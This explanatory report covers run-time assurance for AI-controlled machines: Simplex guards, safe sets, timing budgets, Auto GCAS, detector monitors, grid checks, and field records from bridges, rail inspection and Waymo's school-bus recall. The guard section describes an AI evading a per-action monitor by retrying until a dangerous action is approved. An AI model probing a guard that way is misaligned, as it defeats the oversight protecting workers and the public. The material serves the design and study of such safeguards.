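Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted a safe way to try new control software on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its parts for systems that use deep learning. A high-performance AI controller, which nobody has proved safe, runs the machine most of the time. A simple safe controller is the fallback. A monitor determines which controller should run the machine, and a switch transfers control to it.

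*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the guard as limiting the learned controller's authority to times when the safety conditions hold. The guard does not make the controller itself more reliable. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes this arrangement for functions that developers cannot fully verify before flight. Its second edition also allows for guards that adjust a command slightly instead of replacing it.

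### States from which the fallback still works

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the system within the rules from then on. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because nothing can stop it in time.

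For a vehicle heading straight for an obstacle at distance d, with speed v and braking rate b, the safe set is

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Automatic train protection applies this condition on railways. A train travelling at 40 m/s (144 km/h) that can brake at 0.8 m/s² needs 1,000 m to stop, so if it is still at that speed 600 m from a red signal, it is certain to pass the signal. Onboard equipment therefore compares the train's speed with a braking curve and applies the brakes when the train reaches the curve, whether a person or a program is driving.

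Before passing on each command, the monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to. The command goes through only if that state is in the safe set. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and it can still keep the machine within its limits because the current state is in the safe set. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it. For complicated machines nobody can write the safe set as a formula, so the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state and checks that the machine reaches a known safe condition, such as a standstill, without breaking a limit.

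Designers also need a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI regains control as soon as the state looks safe, it and the fallback controller may alternate rapidly and wear out the machinery. Many designs therefore keep the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator reset.

All of this can be proved, but only for a mathematical model of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real machine behaves very differently from the model. If wet leaves halve the train's braking rate, it needs 2,000 m to stop, and a safeguard using a braking curve calculated for dry rail would apply the brakes far too late.

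### Detection, switching and recovery

The fallback also needs time. In its simplest form, the condition is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

where the last term is the time the system would take to reach the hazard if nothing intervened.

In a hypothetical example, an automated digger is 1 m from an exclusion zone where people are working. Its monitor needs 0.6 s to detect that it is heading for the zone, the switch takes 0.3 s, and the brakes need up to 0.4 s to stop it, for a total of 1.3 s. At 0.5 m/s the digger would reach the zone in 2 s, so the guard has 0.7 s to spare. At 1 m/s it would reach the zone in 1 s, so the guard is too slow. The digger travels 0.9 m before the brakes engage and another 0.2 m while braking, and stops 10 cm inside the zone.

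Under this condition, the digger must stay below 0.77 m/s when it is 1 m away. This limit is slightly cautious, because the digger covers less ground while it is slowing down. Calculating the braking distance properly raises the limit to about 0.92 m/s.

Any delay in the monitor lowers the permitted speed. A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspicious readings in a row. At ten readings a second, waiting for four extra readings adds 0.4 s, which lowers the digger's speed limit from 0.77 to 0.59 m/s.

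### The F-16 that pulled itself up

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the pilot's instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force had begun to install in 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

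Hobbs and colleagues class the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) as a Simplex system whose untrusted controller is a human pilot. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. It starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path touches the terrain plus a buffer. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the resulting last-second manoeuvres as extremely agile.

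The designers ranked three requirements for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, the system must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when equipment it depends on has failed. To avoid interfering with the pilot, it must not act during landings, and the pilot can turn it off.

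This order came from experience with earlier collision avoidance systems. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that, after a decade of work on such systems, flying a working aircraft into the ground was still the Air Force's main cause of aircraft losses. They mainly blamed nuisance warnings, which led pilots to ignore the systems or switch them off. The FAA VAIL project's *gcas introduction* gives the same reason for ranking non-interference above avoiding the ground. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

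The engineers therefore defined a nuisance as any activation that comes before an alert pilot would have acted. They measured this by the time available, which is how long the recovery could be delayed before it would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing. From these results, the engineers decided that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds available is not a nuisance. The student's aircraft was falling fast enough to lose at least 400 m in that time.

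By this definition, an activation with three seconds available is a nuisance even if the pilot is unconscious and about to crash. The limit depends on what pilots will tolerate when they are alert, and the designers accepted a smaller safety margin so that pilots would leave the system on. The FAA later judged a NASA version for small civil aircraft by the same two criteria, protection and nuisance.

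The Arizona case shows that a guard can save an aircraft whose controller has stopped working. But one save is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and the controller in this case was a pilot who had passed out. An AI that keeps working but often flies close to the limits would trigger the guard in quite different situations.

### Rules around a person detector

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, used rule monitors to safeguard a drone's machine learning model, which looked for people near the landing pad. The drone stood in for an air taxi. The rules required it to fly at a height of 20 to 50 m and a speed of at most 10 m/s, keep its camera within 10 degrees of vertical, and stay inside a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map.

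The researchers flew the drone twelve times, with mannequins on the ground for all but the first flight. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them, chosen at random. Across all the labelled images, the model found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images taken within the limits, those figures were 87% and 96%.

The size of the improvement depends on the test, which included six flights designed to break the limits by going too high, too low or too fast or by tilting the camera 45 degrees. An operator who rarely breaks the limits would gain much less. Even within the limits, the model missed about one mannequin in eight, and checks on height or speed cannot detect those misses.

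On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of clear tape on the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the amount of edges was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so a simple threshold would have separated the two. In the runway test, the same four properties had barely changed under frosted blur, which suggests that a monitor has to be tested on each kind of blur it is meant to detect.

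Torens and colleagues tested the monitors without the rest of the guard. The monitors ran on the same computer as the model and were not connected to the autopilot, and a human pilot was responsible for recovery. The researchers also point out that ASTM F3269 leaves the switching thresholds to the user, so anyone who follows the standard must still decide how close to a limit the system can get before it switches.

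### Rules about what a detector reports

A rule can also cover how an AI's outputs behave over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), which turns such rules into small monitoring programs. Engineers write the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values must behave over time. For example,

$$G\big((\text{dist} < 30 \wedge \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{conf} > 0.8)\big)$$

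means that whenever an object less than 30 m away is a pedestrian, the detector's confidence must rise above 0.8 within 0.1 s. G stands for "always" and F for "at some point in the interval".

Yang and Wang tested a monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLOv4. The monitor checked whether the detector reported every pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, which puts the true rate at no more than 3.6% of such scenes, with 95% confidence. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures.

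With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be between about 79% and 99%. The result is also partly circular, because Yang and Wang counted failures by logging breaches of the rule that the monitor enforces. In one scene, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The detector kept detecting the pedestrian throughout, so many tests would not have counted this as a failure.

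In both missed cases, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids labelling a pedestrian as a statue. But identifying pedestrians was the detector's job, so a monitor can apply this rule only if it has another way to tell that the object is a pedestrian.

### Checking a power schedule

Yang and Wang also suggest a rule for power networks, similar to the reservoir check described earlier, but have not tested it. The energy leaving a point in the network must not exceed the energy entering it plus whatever local storage releases. A guard can use this rule to reject an impossible plan without any information about how the AI produced it.

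A plan can be physically possible and still be dangerous. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each rated at 100 MW, and the AI sends 130 MW over the pair. Each line carries 65 MW, which is within its rating. But if lightning disables one, the other has to carry all 130 MW, which is more than its rating. Like the car in front of the wall, this plan is in the constraint set but outside the safe set. Network operators therefore commonly check each schedule against the loss of any single line, which would cap the total at 100 MW in this case. If the AI's plan fails the check, the operator can fall back on a schedule from conventional software.

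This guard has much more time than the one on the digger, because planners make schedules minutes or hours ahead. But it needs an accurate model of the network. If the model shows a line in service that a repair crew has switched off, the guard may approve 100 MW when the one remaining line has to carry all of it. A single lightning strike on that line could then cut off the whole flow.

### Whether the AI still needs its own definition of failure

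A guard of this kind seems to make it unnecessary to define failure inside the AI at all. The best support for this claim is a proof by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper. They assume that the AI has no way around the guard, and they show that

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Here Γ is the chance that the guard's estimate of the physical state is ever wrong, ε is the chance at each step that the guard approves an action it should not, and η is the chance that the safety proof for the fallback does not hold. No term refers to the AI, so the limit would stay the same even if an operator retrained the AI every month or an attacker replaced it halfway through a shift.

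However, a guard that tests each proposed action separately can fail if the AI keeps proposing actions until one is approved. If the guard wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the probability that such an AI gets a dangerous action approved is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. To prevent this, Wan and colleagues first calculate the whole set of safe actions, using a fixed procedure, and let the AI choose only from that set.

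With this proof, failure means the machine breaking a limit rather than the AI making an error. Someone still has to set the limits, such as where the exclusion zone begins or how hot a cable may get. The proof also covers only safety. If the AI gets worse, the fallback takes over more often, and a digger that stops forty times a shift is of little use even though it is safe. To notice the decline before the work suffers, the operator also has to define what counts as degradation in the AI.

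The hazard also has to be measurable. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for two situations that call for different decisions but look similar to the guard's sensors:

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

In this formula, α is the chance that the guard approves an action when it is dangerous, β is the chance that it blocks the same action when it is harmless, and δ is how well the sensors can tell the two situations apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose a heap of earth completely hides a worker from a digger's scanner. Then δ is 0, and a guard that allows digging 95% of the time when nobody is there will also allow it at least 95% of the time when the worker is there. A second scanner that raised δ to 0.9 would lower this minimum to 5%.

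Wan and colleagues point out that such a system can still be safe. The site manager can fence off the heap so nobody can be behind it, or the guard can permit only movements that are safe whether or not someone is there. If no such movement exists, the fallback takes over. A crack detector is harder to guard, because whether a rail is safe to leave in service depends on the crack itself. The railway could set a limit on something it can measure, such as the time since the last ultrasonic test, and slow trains down when the test is overdue. That would limit the damage from a missed crack, but it wouldn't reveal that the detector had missed it.

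If the guard shares a sensor with the AI, one fault can make both fail together. Suppose the AI orders the digger into the exclusion zone once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses one such order in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the digger enters the zone once in a million hours. If 5% of the bad orders occur because mud covers a scanner they share, and the guard misses those orders too, the digger enters about once in 20,000 hours. Extra copies of the same equipment help little. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, the common cause that most worries the nuclear industry in digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the industry's established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

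Auto GCAS also has equipment checks, because a failed navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. It is not allowed to act when a supporting subsystem has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection until the fault clears.

Finally, stopping is not always safe. A train that stops in a burning tunnel may be in more danger than one that keeps going, and cutting off an overloaded feeder may black out a hospital. Designers can choose a fallback that suits the machine, such as the holding circle that Hobbs and colleagues suggest for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air. A machine can have several fallbacks, but two hazards at once may call for different ones. One experimental aircraft system deals with the more urgent hazard first, as a pilot would, so it may leave its permitted airspace while climbing away from the ground.

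A person is the most flexible fallback but usually the slowest. Torens and colleagues' drone, flying at its highest permitted speed, could travel 50 m if its pilot took five seconds to notice an alarm and take control.

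## Field records from bridges, railways and power networks

Records from equipment in service cover months or years of real weather and traffic, while laboratory tests use inputs that the testers chose. However, the correct answers needed to check a system's output are harder to get in the field. For damaged bridges they almost never exist, because owners repair the damage instead of waiting to see how the sensors respond. In this section, "failure" means a wrong output: a missed defect, a false report of a defect, or a forecast that misses demand by more than the operator allowed for.

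### A bridge that engineers damaged on purpose

The Z24 bridge crossed the A1 motorway between Bern and Zürich with a main span of 30 m. According to *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, it had no known structural problems but had to be replaced because a new railway beside the motorway required a bridge with a longer side span. Before the demolition at the end of 1998, researchers damaged the bridge in fifteen steps and measured its vibrations the night after each one. Sensors had already recorded the intact bridge for most of a year, so anyone testing a damage detector on these data knows when the damage began.

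Damage makes a bridge less stiff, which lowers its natural vibration frequencies, so a program can look for damage by tracking them. But temperature also changes the stiffness. Air temperatures at the Z24 bridge ranged from −9 to 36 °C, and *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the resulting change in frequency at about 30%, compared with about 7% for the damage. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) attributes periods of raised frequencies to severe cold, which is thought to have stiffened the deck. A detector with a fixed frequency limit would either raise false alarms in warm weather or miss the damage in cold weather.

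Peeters and De Roeck (2001) dealt with this by using data from the healthy bridge to model how each frequency varies with temperature. The simplest such model is a straight line, and the detector then looks only at the part of the reading that the line does not explain:

$$r = f - (a + bT)$$

f is the measured frequency, T is the temperature, and a and b are fitted to readings from when the bridge was undamaged. As an invented example, suppose the line predicts 4.05 Hz at 5 °C and 3.85 Hz at 25 °C, and readings from the undamaged bridge normally stay within 0.06 Hz of it. A reading of 3.85 Hz is then normal at 25 °C, but at 5 °C it is 0.20 Hz too low and triggers an alarm. Peeters and De Roeck used more elaborate models than a straight line, which fits poorly once frost stiffens the deck. Peeters detected the damage with a model that also took earlier readings into account.

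Some later methods don't require temperature measurements. Principal component analysis, for example, can be used to identify how the frequencies rise and fall together in data from the undamaged structure, and then to remove that shared movement. Any remaining change may indicate damage, provided that damage shifts the frequencies in a different pattern from temperature.

All these methods treat the reference period as normal, so they can mistake harmless changes in a bridge for damage. Nguyen and Zuerbes studied four years of data from a steel and concrete bridge built in Luxembourg in 2006. Besides temperature, they had to consider the force of the vibrations and the normal ageing of concrete, which shrinks and slowly deforms under load. A model fitted in the first year would gradually go out of date even if the bridge were sound. Refitting it every year would solve that problem, but the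 detector would then also treat slow damage as normal.

Correcting for temperature is harder still if a frequency disappears. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) compares measurements of a road bridge from January 2019 and January 2024 with those from June 2022. Several of the winter peaks had almost disappeared in summer, and one lengthwise mode of vibration had vanished. The study attributes this to the deck expanding in the heat, which changes how the bridge is held at its ends. No formula can adjust a missing frequency, and a program designed for a fixed number of peaks might mistake one for another. Three sets of measurements can't show how quickly the change happens, and the study recommends continuous monitoring to find out.

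Tests of damage detectors can easily leave out sensor faults. *System-reliability based multi-ensemble of GAN and one-class joint Gaussian distributions* (2021) tested a learned detector on the Z24 data, but the researchers first checked the channels by hand and kept only the eighteen without visible defects. Others were dead or produced square waves. The result therefore applies to a detector whose inputs a person has screened. In service, a separate monitor would have to screen the channels, for instance by rejecting any that stays flat while its neighbours vibrate. Otherwise, the detector might report a sensor fault as bridge damage.

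The researchers did all the damage to Z24 in one stretch at the end of the record, so nobody can check whether a detector would have noticed the same damage in midwinter.

### Demand forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

Operators learn actual electricity demand almost immediately, so they can directly measure any decline in forecast accuracy. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) describe how lockdown affected the type of model that their employer, the French electricity company EDF, uses as its main forecasting tool. The model adds up the effects of temperature, the calendar and recent demand. Their error measure is the average gap between forecast and actual demand, as a percentage of actual demand.

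The forecast error is usually about 1%, but it rose to about 5% in the first weeks of France's lockdown, which began at midday on 17 March 2020. Demand had already changed the day before. Daily demand began to resemble a Saturday's, but the model kept forecasting normal working-day demand, which was too high. This was concept shift, since the same temperature on the same day of the week now corresponded to lower demand.

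Nobody needed a drift test to notice. The meters showed the errors at once and everyone knew the cause, so experts corrected the forecasts by hand. Finding a model that could correct itself was harder. Obst and colleagues tried several and compared their errors:

| Model | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
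| Self-correcting, assumes no change | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Self-correcting, assumes slow change | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Self-correcting, told the date of the lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Adjusted using Italian data only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of twelve forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The three self-correcting models use a Kalman filter, which changes the weight θ of each effect after every observation:

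$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + K_t\,(y_t-\hat{y}_t)$$

Here y is the actual demand and ŷ is the forecast. The gain K is large when the filter's uncertainty about its weights is high, and small when it is low. After more than seven years of stable data the uncertainty was very low, so the version that assumed no change hardly reacted to the lockdown. The researchers fixed this by resetting the uncertainty to a high value on 16 March. The best single model therefore relied on a person to recognise that conditions had changed. A monitor could do the reset automatically, but only if someone had decided how large an error should trigger it.

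Italy locked down a week before France. Applying the change in Italian demand to France cut the typical error on the first two days from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW, before there were any French data to learn from. This adjustment later made the forecasts worse because Italian demand recovered sooner. The mix of forecasts did best partly because it included one that treated every day as a Saturday. That forecast was poor by itself, with an error of 6.1% in the first month, but it underestimated demand when the others overestimated it.

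These results are retrospective and use observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in real use would have been somewhat larger. The problem also occurred outside France. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that forecasts for Germany and California ran well above actual demand in April 2020. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) still found such breaks in demand hard to capture, even with the lockdown dates known in hindsight.

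### A storm that the monthly average hides

PJM operates the largest electricity grid in the United States, covering all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. In late January 2026, before Winter Storm Fern, it forecast demand above the all-time winter record of 147 GW, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026), the grid's independent market monitor. Actual demand was high but lower than forecast. According to RTO Insider's *PJM* (2026), PJM officials reported relatively high forecast errors to their Operating Committee.

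A forecast that is too high is usually safer than one that is too low, but it still affects decisions. According to Monitoring Analytics, PJM was managing its oil-fired plants to save fuel for the forecast peaks.

The storm barely shows in PJM's monthly statistics. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, give an average hourly error of 1.73% for January, which is lower than their figures for December (1.78%) and February (1.76%). A monthly average can hide a few bad days. For example, if the error were 3.3% on four stormy days and 1.5% on the other 27 (invented figures), the monthly average would be 1.73%. The error at the daily peak is slightly more informative. It was 1.57% in December, 1.87% in January and 1.71% in February, but this rise would not alarm someone who didn't know about the storm.

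PJM also reviews individual cold spells, which is more useful. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists challenges from 12 to 16 December, including demand modelling in the season's first cold weather and temperatures lower than forecast. These two need different remedies, because a better demand model would not correct a wrong weather forecast. Rerunning the model with observed temperatures, as Obst and colleagues did, separates the two sources of error. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists no significant challenges for a second cold spell in mid-January, when the peak was only 1% lower. PJM presented that review, which has a section on forecast accuracy, on 5 February, ten days after the storm left. Meters measure the error within the hour, so most of the delay before a change to the model comes from working out the cause.

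Every weekday, the Texas grid operator ERCOT rates the risk of forecast error two days ahead in its *Forecast Variability Report* (2026). The risk is high if demand could exceed the forecast, or wind or solar output could fall short of it, by more than 3,000 MW, and medium from 1,500 MW. For the peak hours of 23 July 2026, ERCOT rated the risk low for demand and medium for wind and solar. The scale counts only errors that would leave the grid short of power, so an overestimate of demand like PJM's in January would not raise the rating.

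Even the power industry has to wait years to check its long-range forecasts. Utilities tell PJM how much electricity future data centres will need, and many people ask PJM how certain those figures are. Boyd (2026) announced that PJM would therefore publish the accuracy of its data-centre forecasts every May. PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) shows past demand for comparison only where local utilities supplied it, and Boyd notes that the figures may include customers other than data centres.

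### Automated track inspection in the United States

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the American rail safety regulator, has approved trials of automated inspection on most of the country's large freight railroads. In these trials, optical and motion sensors measure track geometry, meaning the distance between the rails, their relative height and how straight and level they run. Software then compares the measurements with the legal limits for the track's speed class, which can be done with little or no AI. Systems that look for broken parts in images often depend on machine learning. According to the FRA's 2023 report to Congress, *Automated Track Inspection Technologies*, these newer systems had not yet proved as accurate or reliable as visual inspection. Because the trials concentrated on geometry, they provide no public record of how well machine learning finds broken parts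 in images.

Six railroads began trials from 2018 onwards to test whether frequent automated measurement could justify fewer visual inspections. Each trial was planned to last 12 to 18 months, but they took between 18 and 32. By September 2021 no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on any test route, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2021). This is weak evidence that fewer visual inspections are safe, because several railroads never reduced theirs below the legal minimum. An advisory group of railroads, unions and others met 11 times to discuss the results and concluded in October 2023 that it could not agree on a recommendation.

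The Federal Railroad Administration had refused several railroads' requests to expand their automated track inspection programmes (*FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*), but in December 2025 it granted a five-year waiver open to all of them. Under the waiver, a railroad can cut visual inspections from two a week to one if it measures the track geometry at least monthly (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025). The railroads had asked for two visual inspections a month. A railroad must return to the normal schedule if the measurements show more than 2.0 defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles.

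These limits work like the safety performance indicators described earlier, but they have a weakness because they measure the track and not the inspection system. If the true rate were 3.0 defects per 100 miles and a misaligned sensor missed half of them, the railroad would report 1.5 and keep the relaxed schedule. The waiver partly guards against this by requiring railroads to keep a log showing that the system was working, and by allowing FRA to run its own inspection cars over the same track and compare the results. FRA's fleet recorded 8,452 geometry exceptions in 188,146 miles during the first 11 months of 2024, or about 4.5 per 100 miles (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024), although the routes and definitions may differ from those under the waiver.

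A railroad could also reduce its defect count by imposing a temporary speed limit instead of repairing the track, because track geometry that is illegal at 60 mph may be legal at 40. FRA encourages speed limits that stay in place until the repair, but forbids railroads from imposing one just before a measurement run and lifting it afterwards.

Neither the 2023 report nor the waiver gives a false-alarm rate. Under the waiver, a trained employee reviews every reading that exceeds a limit and can dismiss it as erroneous. The monthly public reports do not have to include dismissed readings, but they must include the measurements that crews take on site of each remaining defect. An earlier proposal, Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), would have required a signed explanation for every false positive. It would also have required repeated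 runs over the same track to agree within an eighth of an inch. That test finds erratic sensors, but a sensor that always reads a quarter of an inch too wide would pass it, so the proposal also required calibration.

In the argument over staffing, the railroads' trade association told FreightWaves that automated inspection had in some cases reduced geometry defects by 90% (*FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*). The track workers' union says that automated inspection can detect only 26% of all track defects, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). Both claims can be true, because the union's figure also counts defects outside geometry, such as damaged ties and missing bolts. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, which favours the technology, says that some pilots found over ten times as many defects as visual inspection, but a person looking at unloaded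 track is bound to miss small deviations in geometry. Human inspectors can also miss defects because they are overworked, as one probably did before a fatal derailment in Montana in 2021, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*.

The waiver has so far produced little evidence about the effect of fewer visual inspections. CSX planned to start using it in July 2026 on more than 3,000 route miles. The waiver has covered Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, since 2 August, and two of the four derailments near the town this year came after that date. But Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced its visual inspections there, so the number of derailments is not evidence for or against having fewer inspections.

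American and European defect rates are hard to compare because the definitions differ. The Swiss diagnostic trains described earlier find up to 1,500 defects in 2,000 km, or about 120 per 100 miles, which is 60 times the American limit. But the Swiss figure includes many minor faults in individual components, while the American one counts only geometry bad enough to require a lower speed.

### Finding the defects that nobody flagged

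Railway crews inspect the sections that the system flags and confirm or reject each alert, so the railway soon knows the system's precision. But crews aren't sent to check sections where the system reported nothing, so a detector that misses half the defects can still build up an excellent record. Inspecting a random sample of the unflagged sections would fix this.

In an invented example, a system raises 1,000 alerts, each for a different section of track, and crews confirm 700 of them. It reports nothing on another 100,000 sections. Inspectors visit 2,000 of these, chosen at random, and find defects on 4. Each sampled section stands for 50, so the system has missed about 200 defects:

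$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{700}{700 + 200} \approx 78\%$$

This estimate is rough because it depends on only four finds. The 95% confidence interval for missed defects runs from about 55 to 510, which puts recall between roughly 58% and 93%. Finding 16 defects in a sample four times as large would narrow the recall range to 68% to 86%. If the original 2,000 inspections had found nothing, the railway could have been 95% confident that recall was at least 82%, but could not have claimed 100%.

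The railway can make its estimate more precise with the same number of inspections by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged sections scored just below the alert threshold and contain 150 of the 200 missed defects. Inspecting 1,000 sections from this group and 1,000 from the other 90,000, and weighting the defects found by the size of each group, makes the estimate about a fifth more precise. The gain is small because each defect found in the larger group now counts as 90 in the estimate. Leaving that group out would be a mistake, since it contains the missed defects that did not score close to the threshold.

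The inspectors also have to be good at finding defects. If they notice only 80% of them, the 4 they found imply 5 actual defects, and recall falls to 74%. They should not know which sections the system flagged, and they should visit soon after the train has passed, because a crack they find two months later may have formed since then.

American railroads already do something close to this audit. Inspectors who cover the whole line twice a week also see the sections where the automated system reported nothing, and the waiver's monthly reports must state whether the system or a visual inspection found each defect. Comparing the two lists would show which defects the system missed. However, a railroad that uses the waiver halves its visual inspections, so it will have less information about those misses just as it starts to rely more on the system. It could recover some of that information by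 having a second inspector check a few randomly chosen miles each month.

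## Driverless vehicles on public roads

American railroads can find some of what their detectors miss because inspectors still check the same track. Outsiders have done some of this checking for Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2025, a Texas school district counted how often Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, and an Atlanta television station broadcast footage of one doing so.

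American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. All 50 states require other vehicles to stop, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In the Waymo case, "failure" means illegally driving past such a bus. Waymo has recalled its software over this behaviour, so the dispute is about how serious it was.

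### The August 2025 software

Waymo programs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), this feature predated a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

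No part had broken, and the car had recognised the bus well enough to yield to it. The failure occurred because an old feature acted on new predictions, and a test of either one alone could easily miss it. Monitors that check inputs would probably have missed it too, because a stopped school bus on a city street is neither unfamiliar nor an obvious breach of the operational design domain (ODD). A fixed rule like those used on diggers and aircraft would have had a better chance of preventing it. Such a rule could keep a car that has stopped for a school bus from moving until the bus's stop arm is retracted, whatever the planning software outputs, as long as the car can detect the arm. Waymo's remedy is similar, in that the new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

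The first event that Waymo later traced to the defect happened on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release. The first cars received it on 5 November, 44 days after the first known event, and the last on 17 November, 56 days after it.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December. Waymo owns the whole affected fleet and had already updated its software, so no car had to go to a garage. The recall created a public record but did not change the software further.

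### Who noticed

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo with no safety operator on board approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street in Atlanta on 22 September. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. The Atlanta station WXIA-TV showed video of a Waymo driving around a school bus that month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

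Waymo's first known event has the same date, and Waymo says in its filing that it found the event through "field monitoring". The two may be the same event, although NHTSA describes a car that stopped and Waymo describes one that slowed to 5 mph. If so, the filing does not show whether Waymo found the event before the broadcast or because of it.

In one respect, Waymo's monitoring worked as a safety performance indicator should. The engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out, so the company was measuring that rate. But the filing omits the rate, any limit for it, and whether the analysis began before or after NHTSA opened its investigation.

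The Austin school district kept its own count of violations and listed them in a letter to Waymo in November. The count may have come from stop-arm cameras, which photograph passing vehicles and are fitted to at least some of the district's buses. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at the times the district had requested, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

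On 3 December, NHTSA sent Waymo a longer set of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident and, if Waymo had found the incident itself, through which internal process. It also asked how the company checks that its cars obey the signals on buses. Good answers would show how many of the violations Waymo caught unaided, but the public may never see those answers. In a separate investigation, Waymo published a reply with blank space where the numbers of complaints, field reports and citations should be, probably because the company asked for confidentiality.

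### Sorting out the counts

Press accounts give different numbers of violations, mainly because the people counting used different rules.

| Who counted | Violations | Period | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Citations that Waymo links to the August software |
| Austin school district | 19 | Start of the school year to the November letter | Documented illegal passes |
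| Austin school district | 20 | Start of the school year to 1 December 2025 | Citations |
| Atlanta school district | 6 | May to 11 November 2025 | Reported illegal passes |

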